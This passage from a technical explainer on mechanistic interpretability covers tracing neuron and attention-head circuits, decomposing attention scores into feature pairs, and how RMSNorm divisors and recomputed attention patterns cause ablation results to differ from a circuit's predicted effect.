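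Tracing neurons avoids these error terms because it leaves the model's own layers in place. Arora and colleagues showed in 2026 that circuits can be just as sparse in terms of neurons, which makes this approach more practical than it once seemed. But each neuron in the graph may still need more than one description.

Researchers have also trained sparse replacements for attention. Low-rank sparse attention, for example, replaces a layer's heads with many small ones that each read one direction and write one direction, with few active at any position. If such a head has read vector r_h and write vector w_h, the chain becomes

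a A_qp (w_i · r_h)(w_h · r_j)

This makes it easier to describe what each head moves, but it still takes A_qp as given, as does a graph that uses transcoders with the original heads. For example, such a graph can show that a head moved "Potter" from an earlier position, but not why the head attended to that position.

To explain the attention weight, one has to trace the score that produced it. If feature g has activation b at the querying position and feature i has activation a at the attended one, this pair contributes

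a b (w_g W_QK w_iᵀ)

to the score, leaving aside normalisation and rotary embeddings. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers began to break down attention scores into feature pairs in this way. With 50 active features at each position, there are 2,500 pairs for one head and one pair of positions.

Fully explaining one attention score doesn't explain the attention weight, because softmax makes the weight depend on the scores of all the other positions too. A score of 2 gives a weight of 0.88 if one other position has a score of 0, but only 0.07 if a hundred do. Explaining the weight therefore also requires explaining why the other positions scored lower.

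### When the predicted effect is wrong

The last step of the procedure is to intervene on the model, which tests the assumptions behind the chain. If the measured effect differs from the prediction, the obvious things to check are the normalisation divisor and the attention pattern, because the chain holds both fixed.

To see the effect of normalisation, suppose the stream is (4, 3) and neuron j has the read vector r_j = (0, 3). RMSNorm divides the stream by 3.54, which gives a pre-activation of 2.55. Removing an earlier neuron that wrote (4, 0) lowers the divisor to 2.12 and raises the pre-activation to 4.24, although the chain predicts no change because the product of (4, 0) and r_j is zero. In a real model's much larger stream, removing one neuron usually changes the divisor very little, but removing hundreds at once can change it considerably.

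Removing a neuron can also change attention patterns, because its output may affect a head's keys as well as its values. Suppose position 1 has the vector (2, 0), half from neuron i and half from the token embedding, and position 2 has (0, 1). We take W_OV and r_j from the worked example, omit normalisation, and let W_QK have ln 3 in its lower-left corner and zeros elsewhere. The table shows what neuron j receives through the head at position 2 if we remove neuron i.

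| | Weight on position 1 | Input to neuron j |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.9 | 10.8 |
| Neuron i removed, pattern fixed | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Neuron i removed, pattern recomputed | 0.75 | 4.5 |

The chain predicts a drop of 5.4, but the actual drop is 6.3. The additional 0.9 comes from the head attending less to position 1. Running the intervention once with the attention pattern fixed and once with it recomputed separates neuron i's contribution to the content from its contribution to the attention.

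Using gradients instead of ablation doesn't reliably reveal this second contribution. The slope of an attention weight A with respect to its score is A(1 − A), which is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 but only 0.01 at 0.99. As Elhage and colleagues point out, an induction head that puts nearly all its attention on one position therefore has almost no gradient on its keys. A gradient method could give the preceding token almost no credit, even though that token is why the head attends there.
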